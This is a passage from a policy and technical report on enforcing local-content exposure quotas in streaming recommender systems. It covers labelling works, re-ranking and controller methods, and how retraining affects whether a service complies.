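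When Matrosova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Last.fm data for France, Germany and Brazil, they got similar results. But the results often changed when they varied the set-up:

- **Users.** With Deezer's data and the same MusicBrainz labels, both models recommended more local music than users played in all three countries.
- **Training data.** The original models learned from users in every country together. When the researchers trained a separate model for each country on the Last.fm data, NeuMF began to favour local music in Germany, while ItemKNN began to disfavour it in Brazil.
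- **List length.** In one of the tests with separate national models, NeuMF recommended too little local music in lists of up to 45 songs and too much in lists of 50 or more.
- **Labels.** For German Deezer users, NeuMF disfavoured local music according to the artists' country of activity but favoured it according to their country of origin.
- **Chance.** Training a neural network involves some randomness, so the researchers trained each model 20 times. For lists of ten songs in France, NeuMF sometimes favoured local music and sometimes disfavoured it, even with the same type of data and settings.

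The choice of users probably matters because Last.fm attracts music enthusiasts with unusual tastes. The Last.fm sample included only 254 people in France, and their favourite songs were mostly older British rock and trip hop. Brazilians on Deezer had a local share 2.5 times as high as Brazilians on Last.fm. Brazil was also the only country with fairly consistent results on Deezer, where it had the strongest tilt toward local music in almost every test. The researchers suspect this is because many Brazilian users listen to little besides local music, but they did not test this.

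These findings don't support a general claim that recommenders harm or help local music. Both papers tested research models on listening data from 2018 and 2019, and neither tested the system that Deezer used. Even a model with no bias in this sense could miss a quota. For example, a model that recommends 10% local music to people who already play 10% would fall far short of a 35% quota.

### Who certifies a work

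Canadian radio stations have long had to work out for themselves whether each song counts as Canadian, so many research the same songs. Participants in discussions held by V42 Management Consulting unanimously wanted a central database instead. Some broadcasters had treated an artist as Canadian and later learned that the CRTC disagreed.

The CRTC (2026) released the first version of such a database on 29 October 2026, and anyone can download it for free. It began with a large selection of popular Canadian songs, and the regulator plans to add new releases, older songs and more music in French, Indigenous and other languages. Blake (2026) points out in *CRTC Builds a Free Song List for Canadian Radio. Is It Needed?* that the database is meant for radio stations and changes nothing in Apple Music or Spotify.

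CRTC staff decide whether each song qualifies. To apply the music and lyrics criteria, they need to know how the writers divided the credit. The CRTC arranged to buy this information from SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters. The CRTC's *Advance Contract Award Notice* gives an estimated cost of $60,000 for about 35,000 songs over three years, or less than two dollars a song, not counting staff time.

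Even the contract's maximum of 50,000 songs would be a tiny part of a streaming catalogue. It could still cover a large part of what people hear, because listening is concentrated on relatively few songs. The gaps would mostly affect new and obscure artists, whom a discoverability policy is often supposed to help. A streaming service would also need to know which songs the CRTC had examined and rejected. If the database lists only Canadian songs, a missing song may be foreign or may not have been checked yet.

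A state regulator may not be the right body to certify every category. The Indigenous Music Office told a hearing that it was developing its own version of MAPL and a process for verifying artists' Indigenous identity, according to the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 25 septembre 2025* (2025).

### What to do with unlabelled works

Excluding unlabelled works from the calculation gives a service a reason not to label foreign works. Suppose that 30 of every 100 impressions are of local songs and 70 are of foreign songs. If the service removes the labels from songs that make up 20 of those 70 impressions, its local share rises from 30% to 37.5% with no change in what users see.

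Treating every unlabelled work as foreign removes that incentive and encourages the service to find local works it has missed. The disadvantage is that unlabelled works by local artists don't help the service meet its quota. Radio already has this problem. Several broadcasters told V42 Management Consulting that they found it easier to avoid songs whose status was uncertain, and that these were often by emerging artists they had wanted to play.

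A third option is to estimate the local share of the unlabelled works from a sample. In the French MusicBrainz example, a regulator could draw 1,000 of the unlabelled streams at random and research the artists. If 300 were local, the estimate for all streams would be about 36%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7 percentage points. For an exposure quota, the regulator would sample impressions and give those in higher positions a greater chance of selection. Sampling would give a fair total without labels for the whole catalogue, but the service would still need a label for any song it wanted to promote as local.

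A service could protect new artists by letting them declare their own local status when they upload a song. It could accept the declaration until someone checked it, with a penalty for false claims.

### Works with local and foreign authors

Canada's tests are all or nothing. Under the proposed music test, a song would earn the full lyrics point if Canadians wrote at least 50% of the lyrics, and no point otherwise. This threshold gives Canadian writers a reason to bargain for a slightly larger share, or to avoid working with several foreigners at once. Participants in the industry discussions mentioned country musicians whose songs may no longer qualify because the musicians go to Nashville to write and record.

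A drafter should also say whether the shares of several local writers can be combined. The CRTC's proposed wording requires that "a Canadian" write at least 50% of the lyrics, but the notice elsewhere refers to "Canadians". Two Canadians who each wrote 30% would meet the condition only if their shares were combined.

An exposure quota could avoid the sharp threshold by counting a partly local work as a fraction. In the formula for exposure share, *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a local work and 0 for any other, but it could be 0.49 for a song that is 49% local. One hundred impressions of that song would then count as much as 49 impressions of a fully local song in the same position.

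However, the necessary data may be hard to share. Under the terms in its contract notice, the CRTC would need permission to pass SOCAN's data to anyone else. According to the CRTC's *Ongoing Support for the Data Management Tool and Data Enrichment Processes*, the public database contains only information that is not protected. A streaming service could probably learn from it that a song is Canadian, but not the exact Canadian share, such as 49%.

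### Music and programmes made with AI

Canada's 2025 definition of a Canadian programme requires humans to fill the key creative jobs. McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC signals human first approach to AI in Canadian content certification* explains that producers can use AI as a tool, but it can't replace a person in a job that earns points. A screenwriter could therefore use AI to help with a script and still earn two points, but a script with no human writer would earn none.

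The rules for music are less settled. Many participants in the CRTC's music proceeding argued that a song should not count as Canadian unless a human had creative control over it. In its October 2025 letter, the CRTC asked for examples of AI tools that leave a human in control, and asked whether someone could own the copyright in a song that no human had controlled. It also acknowledged that broadcasters may not know when a song is AI-generated.

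MAPL probably already excludes a fully AI-generated song, since no Canadian wrote its music or lyrics, or performed it. But the song's credits may name the person who typed the prompt, and a regulator that relies on those credits would have little reason to doubt them.

A test based only on language is easier to exploit, because a song in French would qualify even if no person had helped make it. Unless the law added a condition about authorship, a streaming service could cheaply generate thousands of songs in French to fill its quota.

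## Writing and enforcing a quota in a ranking

Once a service knows which works are local, it can calculate their exposure share and change its rankings to raise it. It could do this badly, by filling the top places with local songs that hardly anyone wants to hear. Engineers therefore keep the recommender's usual goal, which is to show each user the works with the highest predicted relevance (the model's score for how well a work suits that user), and treat the quota as a limit on how it may pursue that goal:

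$$\text{maximise} \sum_{\text{lists}} \sum_j w_j\, r_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\text{lists}} \sum_j w_j\, x_j \;\ge\; q \sum_{\text{lists}} \sum_j w_j$$

Here *r<sub>j</sub>* is the predicted relevance of the work in place *j*, and *q* is the quota. The position weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and the local-work indicator *x<sub>j</sub>* are the same as in the formula for exposure share.

A quota is a fixed minimum share set by law, regardless of how the model scores local works. Most research on allocating exposure has other aims. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) sorts the usual ones into exposure in proportion to merit, equal treatment of groups, and improvement for whoever is worst off. Some of the methods below aim for an exact share, and a service that used them unchanged would demote local works whenever their share exceeded the legal minimum.

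### Whose exposure counts

The formula adds up exposure over "lists" but doesn't define which lists to include. Suppose that local works get 60% of the exposure for half of a service's users and 5% for the other half, and that both halves see the same number of lists. The aggregate share is 32.5%, so an aggregate quota of 30% would require no change to the rankings. The service could even cut the local share for the first half to 55% and still comply.

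A per-user quota of 30% would force the service to raise the second group's local share from 5% to 30%. If the first group stayed at 60%, the aggregate share would become 45%. The same percentage is therefore much stricter as a per-user quota, and most of the added local works go to people who have shown little interest in them. A government may want this if it aims for everyone to come across local culture. If the aim is to secure income for local artists, it matters less which users see their work.

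A per-list quota is stricter still, because every single list has to comply, including a playlist of Brazilian classics on a Canadian service.

An aggregate quota can also be calculated in two ways. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a survey that includes a minimum exposure for each group of works, averages exposure over users, so each user counts equally. The formula above pools all exposure, so heavier users count more. If the users with a 5% local share see three times as many lists as those with 60%, the average over users is still 32.5%, but the pooled share is only about 19%. If a law requires "30% of exposure" without specifying the calculation, that service would meet the quota under the first method and fall far short under the second.

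### The period and the screens

A long compliance period gives a service room to adapt to new releases and seasonal habits, but it also lets a shortfall build up. A service that averaged 20% for the first nine months of a year would need 60% in the last three to reach 30% overall. Users would notice the change, and the regulator would face pressure to excuse the shortfall. A rolling period, such as the previous 90 days, avoids a single deadline.

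A per-user quota needs to be measured over a longer period than an aggregate one. Someone who opens a film app twice a month sees so few lists that a daily quota would amount to a per-list quota.

The rule also has to name the parts of the app it covers. If it covers only the home page, a music service could comply while its autoplay queue, which chooses the next song when an album ends, stayed almost entirely foreign. If local music gets 30% of the exposure on the home page and 10% in autoplay, and autoplay accounts for three times as much exposure as the home page, the overall local share is 15%. Combining exposure from the two also requires weighting each type, since a song that starts automatically gets attention more reliably than a cover image halfway down a page.

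A quota is most awkward to apply to search. When someone types the name of a foreign band, a local band is a bad first result. A drafter could exempt searches for a named artist or title and apply the quota to broad ones such as "music for running".

### Reordering a single list

A service can apply a quota by reordering the works after the model has scored them, which engineers call re-ranking. In a list of ten with the logarithmic weights introduced earlier, two local songs in places 1 and 5 get 30.5% of the exposure. Four local songs in places 7 to 10 get only 27.3%, so that list would fail a 30% exposure quota despite having twice as many local songs.

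To repair the ranking with the smallest loss of relevance, the service has to compare the possible changes. Suppose the six foreign songs at the top have predicted relevance from 0.60 down to 0.50, and the four local songs below them from 0.48 down to 0.42, all in steps of 0.02. The table shows some of the possible lists, with the songs in each group kept in order of relevance.

| Places of the four local songs | Local exposure share | Loss of position-weighted relevance |
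|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9, 10 (original) | 27.3% | none |
| 3, 8, 9, 10 | 30.9% | 0.41% |
| 5, 6, 7, 10 | 30.1% | 0.25% |
| 4, 7, 8, 10 | 30.1% | 0.24% |

Moving the best local song up until the list meets the quota is the obvious repair, but it lowers the ranking's quality more than moving three local songs a shorter distance. There are only 210 ways to place four local songs in ten places, so a computer can check them all. With hundreds of candidates for the ten places, there are too many combinations to check, so services need a shortcut. One common approach, which *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) calls slot-wise re-ranking, fills the list one place at a time.

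A simpler rule would require a minimum share of local works in every stretch that starts at the top of the list, such as the first two places or the first three. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, describe earlier work that took this approach. The rule's effect depends heavily on rounding. With a 30% minimum, if the required number of local songs is rounded down, they can sit as low as places 4, 7 and 10, where they get 23% of the exposure. If it is rounded up, they must be at least as high as places 1, 4 and 7, which gives them at least 39%.

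### Choosing between several lists at random

Re-ranking a single list usually overshoots the quota a little, because songs can move only by whole places. Singh and Joachims avoid this by letting the service choose between several orderings at random. Their method sets the probability *P<sub>ij</sub>* that work *i* appears in place *j*:

$$\text{maximise} \sum_i \sum_j P_{ij}\, r_i\, w_j$$

Each work's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each place's. The quota becomes one more condition:

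$$\sum_{i \text{ local}} \sum_j P_{ij}\, w_j \;\ge\; q \sum_j w_j$$

The probabilities appear in these expressions only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up, which makes this a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly. The service then proceeds as follows:

1. It enters the predicted relevance, the position weights and the quota.
2. It solves for the table of probabilities.
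3. It breaks that table down into complete rankings, each with its own probability. A mathematical theorem guarantees that this is possible.
4. It draws one of those rankings and shows it to the user.

For the ten songs above, the best solution puts local songs in places 4, 6, 8 and 10 about 65% of the time and in places 5, 7, 9 and 10 otherwise. Local songs get 30.6% of the exposure in the first ordering and 28.8% in the second, which averages exactly 30%. This solution loses 0.23% of relevance, slightly less than the best single list.

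The method guarantees only the average, so it can't satisfy a per-list quota and may not satisfy a per-user quota either. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity so that a user who repeats a search gets the same ranking. If a service did that with a home page, about a third of users in this example would stay at 28.8%.

Singh and Joachims tested the method on a made-up example of six job applicants, three men and three women, whose relevance to employers differed by no more than 0.05. Ranked by relevance, the men took the top three places. Requiring equal average exposure for both sexes lowered the total position-weighted relevance from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. They also point out that the same constraint would produce the same ranking if the women's relevance were close to zero. With their values for that case, the loss would be about 21%. The relevance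 lost to a quota therefore depends mostly on how much less relevant the promoted works are, and the method can only minimize that loss.

Another test used 25 news articles from two sources. When they were ranked by relevance, one source's highest article was in fifth place. The equal-exposure rule raised that source's highest position to first or second.

The original method assigns every candidate a place. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts it to a short list drawn from many candidates, which is what a streaming service shows. With 300 candidates and ten places, the adapted method has to calculate 3,000 probabilities instead of 90,000. But a service would still have to repeat the calculation for every list, and an aggregate quota combines all users' lists into one very large problem.

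### Training the model to meet the quota

A service can instead build the quota into the model. Training normally adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors. The service can add a penalty that grows when local works fall short:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \, \max(0,\; q - \hat{s})^2$$

Here *ŝ* is the estimated exposure share of local works under the current model, and *λ* sets how much the shortfall matters.

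Training adjusts the model in tiny steps that reduce the loss. But a tiny change in scores usually leaves the order of a list unchanged, so the exposure share stays the same and can't guide training. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) solves this by drawing many random rankings from the model's scores and averaging the exposure, because the average changes smoothly with the scores. An addendum corrects the paper's original formula for how exposure responds to the scores. The corrected formula has to account for works that get no place in the list.

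A penalty also tends to leave the local share below the quota. Suppose local works would get 20% without a rule, the quota is 30%, and accuracy falls with the square of the change in the local share. If the penalty has the same weight as accuracy, the local share settles at 25%, and if it has nine times the weight, at 29%. The service can compensate by setting a target above the legal minimum, but it has to find the right target by trial and error.

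*End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2021) avoids the shortfall by solving the linear programme as part of training, which takes more computation but ensures that every ranking policy the model produces satisfies the constraint.

If a service trains its model to meet the quota, it has to train and test the model again whenever the government changes the quota, for example from 30% to 35%. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) gives this as a reason for enforcing exposure targets in a separate step after scoring. A separate step also lets the service replace its model without changing how it enforces the quota.

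### Adjusting a boost from day to day

For an aggregate quota, a service can avoid solving the very large linear programme by adding the same boost to every local work's score and sorting each list as usual. This maximises total relevance plus the boost times total local exposure, so no other set of lists with at least as much local exposure can have more total relevance. The service therefore needs to find only one number, the smallest boost that meets the quota. The added exposure goes mainly to users whose lists already had local works close to the top.

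The right boost changes as users, songs and models change. A controller, which works like a thermostat, can keep adjusting it. A simple rule sets the next day's boost in proportion to the shortfall that local works have built up so far:

$$b_{t+1} = k \, \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} (q - s_i)\right)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the local exposure share on day *i*, and *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. The boost rises after a day below the quota and falls after a day above it. If the running share since the start exceeds the quota, the boost is zero.

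Suppose the quota is 30% of exposure, local works get 20% without a boost, and each 0.01 of boost adds one percentage point to their share. Total exposure is the same every day, and *k* is 0.005 per percentage point.

| Day | Boost | Local share that day | Accumulated shortfall | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 10 points | 20% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 25% | 15 points | 22.5% |
| 3 | 0.075 | 27.5% | 17.5 points | 24.2% |

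The boost for day 4 is 0.0875. It then rises towards 0.10, the level that keeps the daily share at 30%. The accumulated shortfall levels off at 20 points, so the running share after 100 days is 29.8%. To be safe, a service could aim slightly above the quota or start with a boost that worked in a trial.

If *k* were four times as large, the boost would jump to 0.20 on day 2, raising the local share to 40% and eliminating the accumulated shortfall. The boost would then drop to zero and the share to 20%, and the cycle would repeat. The running share would be exactly 30% every second day, so a regulator that looked only at the yearly figure would miss the large daily swings in what users saw.

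Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, developed a controller of this kind, though its target is exposure in proportion to each group's average relevance. They prove that the gap from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* for any positive correction strength, as long as placing an underexposed group first helps it catch up. They also report that a high strength can cause swings and a low one slows the correction.

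Their first test simulated users choosing among 30 left-leaning and right-leaning news articles. The second used 10,000 users' ratings of 100 films from five production companies, taken from the film site MovieLens, with missing ratings filled in by prediction. In both tests, the controller greatly reduced the unfairness they measured, with what they describe as a small loss in ranking quality. It performed about as well as a linear programme and needed far less computation.

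Morik and colleagues found that a controller designed to give fair shares of clicks could make the distribution of exposure less fair. A service that tries to meet a listening target may therefore miss an exposure quota, and lawmakers who set both would need to check that they are compatible.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, balance attention over time by choosing, for each new ranking, the order that best makes up for past imbalances without letting the ranking's quality fall below a set fraction of the original. They tested the method on about 10,000 Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using review scores as relevance and repeating the same rankings thousands of times. Many listings had nearly identical scores, so the method could rotate them through the top places with little loss of quality, often less than the limit allowed.

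Under a strict limit on quality loss, unfairness sometimes kept growing. A company might prefer such a limit because it knows the most it can lose on any list. A legal quota must instead guarantee the exposure share and keep the loss of quality as small as possible.

### Accuracy lost in recent offline tests

Chinta and colleagues at JPMorganChase wanted to guarantee several categories of content a set share of first place, as a contract might require. They compared a controller with a crude hard quota that moves a category to the bottom of the list once it exceeds its share. The controller makes gradual changes, which are larger where the model is less sure of its prediction.

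The tests used artificial data and records from KuaiRand-Pure, a public dataset of 27,285 users and 7,583 short videos. Each test had five categories. The gap in the table is the sum of the differences between each category's actual and target shares of first place.

| Data and targets | Method | Gap before and after | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 20% each | Hard quota | 24.7 → 7.3 points | 9.9% |
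| Artificial, 20% each | Controller | 24.7 → 2.4 points | 2.6% |
| Artificial, from 10% to 30% | Controller | 54.7 → 11.6 points | 5.3% |
| Short videos, 20% each | Controller | 12.2 → 1.0 points | 0.2% |

The test with unequal targets is closest to a demanding local quota, because the least popular category had the highest target. That category's share rose from 11.5% to 27.4%, short of its 30% target, so it would have failed a strict rule. The loss for the short videos was tiny partly because the least popular category already had a 15% share and needed only five more points.

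The controller was less effective when the target covered every place in the list, with logarithmic weights, instead of just first place, and closed about half of the gap on both kinds of data. When Chinta and colleagues gave heavy weight to a second goal, a more varied mix of content near the top, the gap grew to 63 points, much larger than with no controller. Streaming services often have other rules about the order of songs, so they would need to test those rules together with the quota.

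All the losses are estimates based on predicted clicks, because no users saw the reordered lists. People might skip the promoted items more often than predicted, or discover that they like them. The tests also treat each category as one item, so they provide little evidence about whether a service has enough good local songs for each listener.

### Exposure guarantees in live services

The closest equivalent to an exposure quota already in use is in advertising, where advertisers can buy a guaranteed number of impressions. *HMAF* (2026) describes a system that combines such contracts with ordinary ad auctions at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company. Each day, the system uses a traffic forecast to plan how to divide exposure. It applies the plan when it shortlists candidate ads and again when it ranks them, and a controller makes small corrections during the day. Meituan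 tested the system on half its users for two months. The ranking step took no more than 50 milliseconds per page view, so planned exposure is technically feasible on a busy service.

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that sets a minimum and maximum number of items to receive extra exposure, while keeping expected revenue above a target. In theory an item can receive part of the extra exposure, but to save time the live version gives each item either all of it or none. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a live system that moved exposure from popular items to less popular ones. Neither system guarantees a fixed group of items a share of exposure.

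The Japanese job platform Timee caps how often it recommends each job listing. Workers save listings they like and get a notification when an employer offers a new shift. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* that the usual recommender kept promoting popular listings with few shifts available. They gave each listing an exposure limit that changed with its number of unfilled shifts. In a simulation, this raised the share of job seekers who found work in each round from 57.6% to 70.0%, while fixed limits raised it to 64.2%.

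Timee then used the system in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026 and compared the results with neighbouring Iwate. Matches increased, and fewer listings had very low exposure. With only one prefecture in each group, a local event could have contributed to the difference, but the trial still shows that a large platform can run adaptive exposure limits.

Limiting foreign works to 70% of total exposure would be the same as a 30% local quota. Limiting each foreign song separately would not guarantee local works that 30%, because the exposure taken from one foreign hit could go to another.

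### Local works missing from the candidates

All the re-ranking methods work only with the candidates they receive. If a music service's first stage picks 300 songs for a user and only one is local, that song can get at most 22% of the exposure in a list of ten, even in first place. Two local songs can get at most 36%. If none of the candidates are local, local songs get no exposure, however large a boost the re-ranking gives them.

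An aggregate quota can be difficult to meet when some users have no local candidates, even if many others have plenty. Suppose that users with no local candidates account for 40% of all exposure. To meet a 30% quota, the service has to give local works an average of 50% of the exposure in everyone else's lists. If users with no local candidates account for more than 70% of exposure, the service can't meet the quota even by showing everyone else only local works.

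A controller would raise the boost every day to no effect and accumulate a large shortfall. If engineers later fixed the candidate stage, the controller would show far too many local works until it had made up the shortfall. A limit on the accumulated shortfall would prevent this.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that if the first stage passes on too few relevant items from a group, the candidates can be "irrecoverably unfair". It proposes setting each group's cut-off so that, with a stated level of confidence, enough relevant items get through. More simply, a streaming service could reserve, say, 30 of its 300 candidate places for the local works that best match the user.

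The reserved songs also have to be good matches. Biega and colleagues' method considered only 100 listings at a time, some chosen for relevance and the rest because they were owed attention. When none of the listings owed attention could take the top place without breaking the quality limit, the method went back to showing the most relevant listings, and unfairness began to grow again.

Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter found in *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) that an unbalanced first stage can make exposure unequal even if the second stage is completely random. Suppose that one foreign hit is a candidate for every user, while each local song is a candidate for one user in a hundred. If the service shuffles the candidates, the hit still gets about a hundred times the exposure of each local song. Ranking by relevance might reduce the difference if many users don't much like the hit. A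 company therefore can't show that its system treats local works evenly just by showing that its final ranking does.

### Why calibration is not a quota

Streaming companies may propose calibration as an alternative. A calibrated recommender matches the mix of works in each user's list to the mix in that user's past behaviour. If 20% of the songs someone played were local, about 20% of the recommendations should be too. Matrosova and colleagues measured the difference between those two percentages on Deezer and Last.fm. Perfect calibration would make that difference zero for every user.

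Ranking only by predicted relevance can easily leave out a user's smaller interests, and calibration prevents this. Without calibration, someone who listens mostly to American rock and sometimes to Quebec folk might see no folk. Calibration could raise this user's exposure to local music without recommending anything unwelcome.

Calibration sets no national minimum for local works. If they make up 12% of what people play, a calibrated service will recommend about 12% local works, and if that share falls to 8%, the recommended share will fall too. The service doesn't have to recommend any local songs to someone who has never played one. Past listening also partly reflects what the service recommended, so calibration can preserve an imbalance that the service helped to create.

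*Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) measures calibration separately from how a whole system divides exposure among groups of items. A service can do well on one and badly on the other. A law could include both, for example by combining an aggregate quota with a limit on how far any user's local share may move from their past listening, but the two can conflict. If half of users have a local share of 20% and the other half 5%, and the service may add no more than ten percentage points for anyone, the aggregate share can reach at most 22.5%. To enforce a 30% quota, the law would have to let the service exceed the limit.

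## What happens to compliance when the ranking is learned

An exposure quota changes what users play, which changes the data used to train the next version of the model. A boost that gives local works 30% of exposure in January may therefore give them a larger or smaller share in June, even if nobody has adjusted it.

Nobody seems to have published a test that enforces a national content quota while repeatedly retraining a recommender. The closest evidence comes from simulations without a quota, simulations that promote female artists, and live experiments that boosted other kinds of content. Some effects also follow from the arithmetic of ranking.

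### Local music over 100 rounds of retraining

*Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulates how the local share changes when a recommender keeps learning from its own results. The simulation used the 2018–19 listening records of 11,776 Last.fm users, covering about 100,000 tracks, and took each artist's country from MusicBrainz. On average, 18% of the tracks in a user's record were by artists from the user's own country, which for American users meant American music.

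Each round of the simulation had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a model on 75% of the records and used most of the rest to choose the best version.
2. The model recommended ten tracks that each user had not yet played.
3. Each simulated user played one of the ten. The track in first place had about a 15% chance and the track in tenth place about 6%.
4. The researchers added these plays to the records and began the next round.

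The simulation ran for 100 rounds with each of six models. The table compares the results with what users had played beforehand. The changes are relative, so a 39.7% fall takes the local share from 18% to about 11%.

| Model | Local share of recommendations | Change in that share | Change in US share of recommendations | Change in local share of users' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | 9% | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% |
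| NeuMF | 11% | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | 14% | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% |
| BPR | 17% | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | 17% | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% |
| ItemKNN | 18% | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% |

In the first round, every model except LightGCN already recommended a different share of local content from the one users had played. NeuMF and MultiVAE then moved further from that share over time, while BPR and ItemKNN seemed to move back towards 18%.

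The results vary widely by country. With NeuMF, the local share of users' records fell by 3% for American users, 34% for German users, 40% for French users and 47% for Polish users. ItemKNN was roughly neutral on average, but it lowered the local share by 15% for British users and raised it by 29% for Polish users. A regulator would need results for its own country, from the model the service actually uses.

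In many countries, local music's share fell without a significant rise in US music's share. Lesota and colleagues suspect that music from various other countries gradually replaced local music because there was so little local music in the data to begin with.

The simulated users always played one of the ten recommended tracks, never searched for anything and never played a song twice. They chose by position alone, so a Finnish listener was no more likely to pick a Finnish song than an American song in the same position. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), which introduced the rule for choosing tracks, notes that people often replay the same song. Real listeners who return to old favourites would keep the data closer to their existing tastes, so the local share would probably drift more slowly.

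The data also limit the findings. Last.fm users are not typical listeners, and American artists made 40% of the tracks in the sample. Small differences between the models may be due to chance, given how much results can vary between training runs. The large falls with NeuMF and MultiVAE are more convincing, but only as evidence that some models drift away from local music without a constraint.

### Why a fixed boost can stop working

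Lesota and colleagues did not enforce a quota, so their results can't show how a controlled one would behave. They do help explain why a service can't choose a boost once and leave it alone. To see this, assume that a boost multiplies the odds of local exposure by a constant *k*:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = k\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here *s* is the local share without the boost and *s′* is the share with it. Raising the share from 18% to 30% requires a *k* of about 1.95. If retraining lowers the unboosted share to 11%, as happened with NeuMF, the same boost raises it to only 19%. The service would need a *k* of about 3.5 to get back to 30%.

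This calculation leaves out the boost's effect on the data. A boost adds plays of local songs, which could slow the decline, but it also shows local songs to listeners who ignore them, which could speed it up.

The best live evidence comes from YouTube Music. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed boost on its home page for songs and albums from the previous week, rather than for local works. Impressions of new releases rose in the first days, then fell sharply back to the level of the comparison group. Over two weeks, with millions of daily visitors, the boost had no significant effect on engagement with new releases. Engagement with the home page as a whole fell by 0.28%.

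Ranganathan and colleagues give two reasons. The home page has rules that demote items people keep seeing without clicking, and these reacted quickly to the boost. The model also trains continuously on the last four weeks of data, so it could learn that the boosted items got many impressions but relatively few clicks.

The demotion rules were probably the main cause in this test. YouTube could not train a separate model of this size on the experimental group alone, so most of the training data presumably came from users without the boost. If YouTube had boosted new releases for everyone, retraining might have had a larger effect.

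With a fixed boost, engineers can recognise drift when the local exposure share keeps falling. The controller described in the previous section would correct the share but hide the drift, because it keeps the share at 30% by raising the boost. The service should therefore record the boost as well as the share. It can also calculate the unboosted ranking for a sample of requests, without showing it to anyone, to learn what share of exposure local works would get without the boost.

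### When retraining helps

Retraining can also make a target easier to meet. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) simulated a music recommender that moved every male artist down a fixed number of places. Women made up about 25% of its recommendations at first, roughly their share of listening. Simulated users played everything in their top ten, and the researchers retrained the model 20 times.

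Moving male artists down seven places raised women's share to almost two percentage points above their original share of listening, and moving them down 20 places raised it by more than six. Ranking accuracy fell by an average of 4.9% with the seven-place move and 15.0% with the 20-place move. Over time the rule had to move fewer artists, because the model itself had started recommending more women.

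This outcome was almost guaranteed, since users who play whatever they see will always confirm the new ranking. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) therefore compared four kinds of simulated listener over five rounds of retraining. The first played all ten recommendations, the second played each with a 50% chance, and the third worked down the list and might stop early. The fourth also worked down the list but was 10% more likely to play music by men. Women's exposure depended much more on the re-ranking method than on the kind of listener, and it changed little from round to round.

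Apart from the bias towards men, even these listeners were as likely to play an artist who suited them badly as one who suited them well. The simulation therefore can't show whether promoted artists would do poorly with the wrong audience and then fall in the ranking when the model learns from the results.

FA\*IR, one of the methods in the 2024 study, had a target of 50%, which makes it the closest published equivalent to a quota that stays in force through retraining. It improved women's exposure less than any other method in the study, including one that only moved the highest-ranked woman to first place.

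The reason is probably that FA\*IR intervenes only when a group's share is statistically significantly below the target. In a list of ten with two women, a standard test at the 5% level can't rule out that the true share is 50%. By the same test, a list of ten with one local song would satisfy a 30% quota. A law should therefore not define a breach as a "statistically significant" shortfall in individual lists.

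### Who receives the added local works

Another problem can arise without drift. As the previous section explained, a service meets an aggregate quota with the least loss of predicted relevance by giving every local work the same boost. A local work then overtakes a foreign one only if its predicted relevance falls short by less than the boost. The service therefore adds local works where they displace foreign works that are only slightly more relevant.

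A hypothetical Canadian service has two groups of users, each with 1,000 units of exposure. Folk listeners already get 40% Canadian music, and K-pop fans get none. Replacing one unit of foreign exposure with Canadian exposure reduces clicks by 0.02 among the folk listeners and by 0.20 among the K-pop fans.

To reach 30% of the total, the service needs 200 more units of Canadian exposure. It can give them all to the folk listeners and lose 4 clicks, but the K-pop fans will still see no Canadian music. A 30% per-user quota would instead require giving the K-pop fans 300 units, losing 60 clicks.

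| Rule | Folk listeners | K-pop fans | All users | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 30% aggregate quota | 60% | 0% | 30% | 4 |
| 30% aggregate quota and 10% per-user quota | 50% | 10% | 30% | 22 |
| 30% per-user quota | 40% | 30% | 35% | 60 |

In practice, the loss from each further replacement would grow, because the service would use its best local songs first. But the loss has to grow a lot before the result changes much. If it rose steadily from 0.02 to 0.20 over the first 180 units, the folk listeners would get those 180 and the K-pop fans only the remaining 20, for Canadian shares of 58% and 2%.

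New users may also receive a disproportionate number of local works. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) explains that a service with no data on someone tends to estimate that person's tastes as the average of everyone else's. These estimates are rarely very high for any item, so an unpopular item appears to suit the person only slightly less than a popular one. The paper derives this for a rule that treats items fairly, but a quota would create a similar incentive. The real difference could be much larger than predicted, because new users also have strong tastes that the service hasn't learned yet.

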